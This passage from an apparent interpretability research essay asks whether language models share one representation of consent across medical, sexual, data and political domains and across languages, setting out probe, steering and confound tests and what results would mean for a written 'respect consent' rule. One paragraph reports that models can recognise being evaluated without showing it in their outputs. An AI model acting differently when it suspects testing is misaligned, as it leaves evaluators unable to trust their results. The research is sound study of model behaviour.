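The joint probe does well with or without a core, so the tests on domains left out of training matter most.

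The last row corresponds to the first step of Stratified INLP. The joint probe points along the average of the four vectors. Removing that direction leaves four remainders that add up to zero, so a probe for one domain gets the others partly backwards whether or not the domains share a core. A score below 0.5 at this stage therefore doesn't mean that the model represents surgical and political consent as opposites.

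A more informative test is whether each domain's new probe still works in its own domain. In the example with a core and offsets, the probe would score 0.89. If the model had only the core, the probe would score 0.5, because nothing would be left to detect.

The researcher can repeat all of this with languages in place of domains, for example by training on surgery in English and testing on surgery in Japanese.

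### Steering with each direction

A probe can classify examples correctly using a direction that the model itself never uses. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) requires a direction that reliably controls a behaviour to produce it when added and suppress it when removed. Adding the valid-consent direction while the model reads a story about a threatened patient should make the model treat her consent as valid. Removing the direction should make the model worse at distinguishing her from a willing patient. The test should also cover actions, such as whether an AI assistant books her operation.

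A latent can predict a model's behavior well but have little effect on it. In *The Culture Within* (2026), one SAE latent predicted whether a model would resist a stated cultural norm with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, but turning it on changed only about 3% of answers.

Random directions are an important control, because any large change to the activations may affect the answers. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a direction that shifts a model between judging by rules and judging by consequences. Two random directions shifted the answers 37% and 45% as much.

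### What each view predicts

| View | Probes in other domains | Probes in other languages | After removing the general direction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-independence | Work well | Work about equally well from any language to any other | Little is left in any domain | The general direction works, whichever language it came from |
| Dominant-language | Work well | Work best from English | Little is left, except distinctions that English doesn't make | English directions work best in every language |
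| Fragmentation | Fail on a domain left out of training | May work within one domain | Every domain's own probe still works | Each direction affects only its own domain |
| Coexistence | Work, but worse than in their own domain | May work better for the general direction than for specific ones | Probes still work at home but no longer transfer | General and specific directions can both have effects |

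The first two views are mainly about languages, so their predictions about domains assume that the model has a single concept of consent. Mixed results are possible. For example, a model could have four separate concepts of consent and share each one across all its languages.

### Other things a probe might detect

A direction that transfers between all four domains could still represent something other than consent. These are the main alternatives, with cases that would expose them:

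| Possible confound | Control |
|---|---|
| The word "consent" | Scenarios with "agreed" or a nod instead, and texts that mention consent without anyone giving it |
| Approval | A foolish tattoo that someone freely chose, and a helpful operation on a patient who refused it |
| Agreement | The same yes in both versions of a pair |
| Legality | A haircut from an unlicensed barber, freely chosen, and a surgical form that meets every rule but that the patient didn't understand |
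| Harm | A painful boxing match between willing adults, and a harmless photograph of someone who said no |
| What the reader expects | Scenarios inside ordinary emails or news reports, with no question attached |

The word "consent" is a serious problem for such a test, because what looks like a representation of the concept may only respond to the word. When Liga and colleagues added "morally" to the end of non-moral phrases, such as one about a good harvest, the SAE latents they had identified as moral were 70–99% as active as on moral phrases with the same ending. Without the word, those latents were barely active, even on moral phrases.

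Approval is harder to separate because violations of consent are usually bad. Suppose a probe gives these average scores:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid consent** | 3 | 1 |
| **Invalid consent** | 2 | 0 |

In the full table, consent accounts for 1 point and the outcome for 2. A study that compared only the usual cases, valid consent to something good and invalid consent to something bad, would find a difference of 3 points and attribute all of it to consent. The same table layout works for harm and legality.

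Expectations are hard to rule out because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes at each model's best layer could distinguish evaluation from ordinary use with an AUROC above 0.7, but at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had noticed. Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested is therefore not a reliable check.

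A better test is to adapt Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted data. The researcher asks the model to answer as someone who doesn't care about consent, so the expected answer is the wrong one. If the probe's scores on the scenarios reverse, it was tracking the expected answer rather than whether the consent was valid.

### What the results would mean for a written rule

Suppose a developer writes "respect consent" into a model's rules and trains the model to follow them, using mostly medical examples. If a general consent direction drives behaviour in every domain, the training will probably carry over to requests about sex or personal data, and a modest number of checks in each domain may be enough. The model's concept of consent may still differ from the developer's. If it resembles the ordinary concept that Sommers found, the model will count threats against consent much more than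 lies, and the rule should mention deception.

If the general direction is detectable but doesn't drive behaviour, as in the steering experiment on truth, the developer could still use it to flag conversations for review in all four domains. But the developer would still have to train and test the model in each domain. If there is no general direction, the developer would have to do the same, and it would also be safer to replace the two-word rule with an explanation of what counts as valid consent in each domain.

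The most misleading result would be a common core that represents only approval of an action, not consent to it. The model would pass most tests, because ignoring someone's consent is usually also unkind or harmful. It would fail when a competent patient refuses a beneficial treatment, because treating her anyway seems kind. In such cases, a rule about consent adds the most to a general instruction to be helpful.

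If the core worked well only in English, the developer would need examples in other languages, including scenarios that people wrote in those languages.

Even a core that drives behaviour helps only if the model recognises that consent is at stake. Lyu and colleagues asked six chatbots for messages justifying abuse, with and without a short preamble that mentioned an EU directive on violence against women and warned that outputs supporting digital abuse would count as harmful. With the preamble, all six refused nearly every request, including the four that had almost never refused without it. They may have been reacting only to the warning, but the result suggests that a rule should name situations the model tends to overlook, such as tracking a spouse.

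Developers can also test the wording of a rule. *MedConstBench* (2026) gives models medical-ethics questions with one of three written constitutions or none, and grades the answers on twelve criteria, three of which concern the patient's autonomy. A version with questions about sex, data and government could show whether a rule that works in medicine also works in those domains, but it couldn't show whether the model uses one representation of consent for all four domains or a separate one for each.
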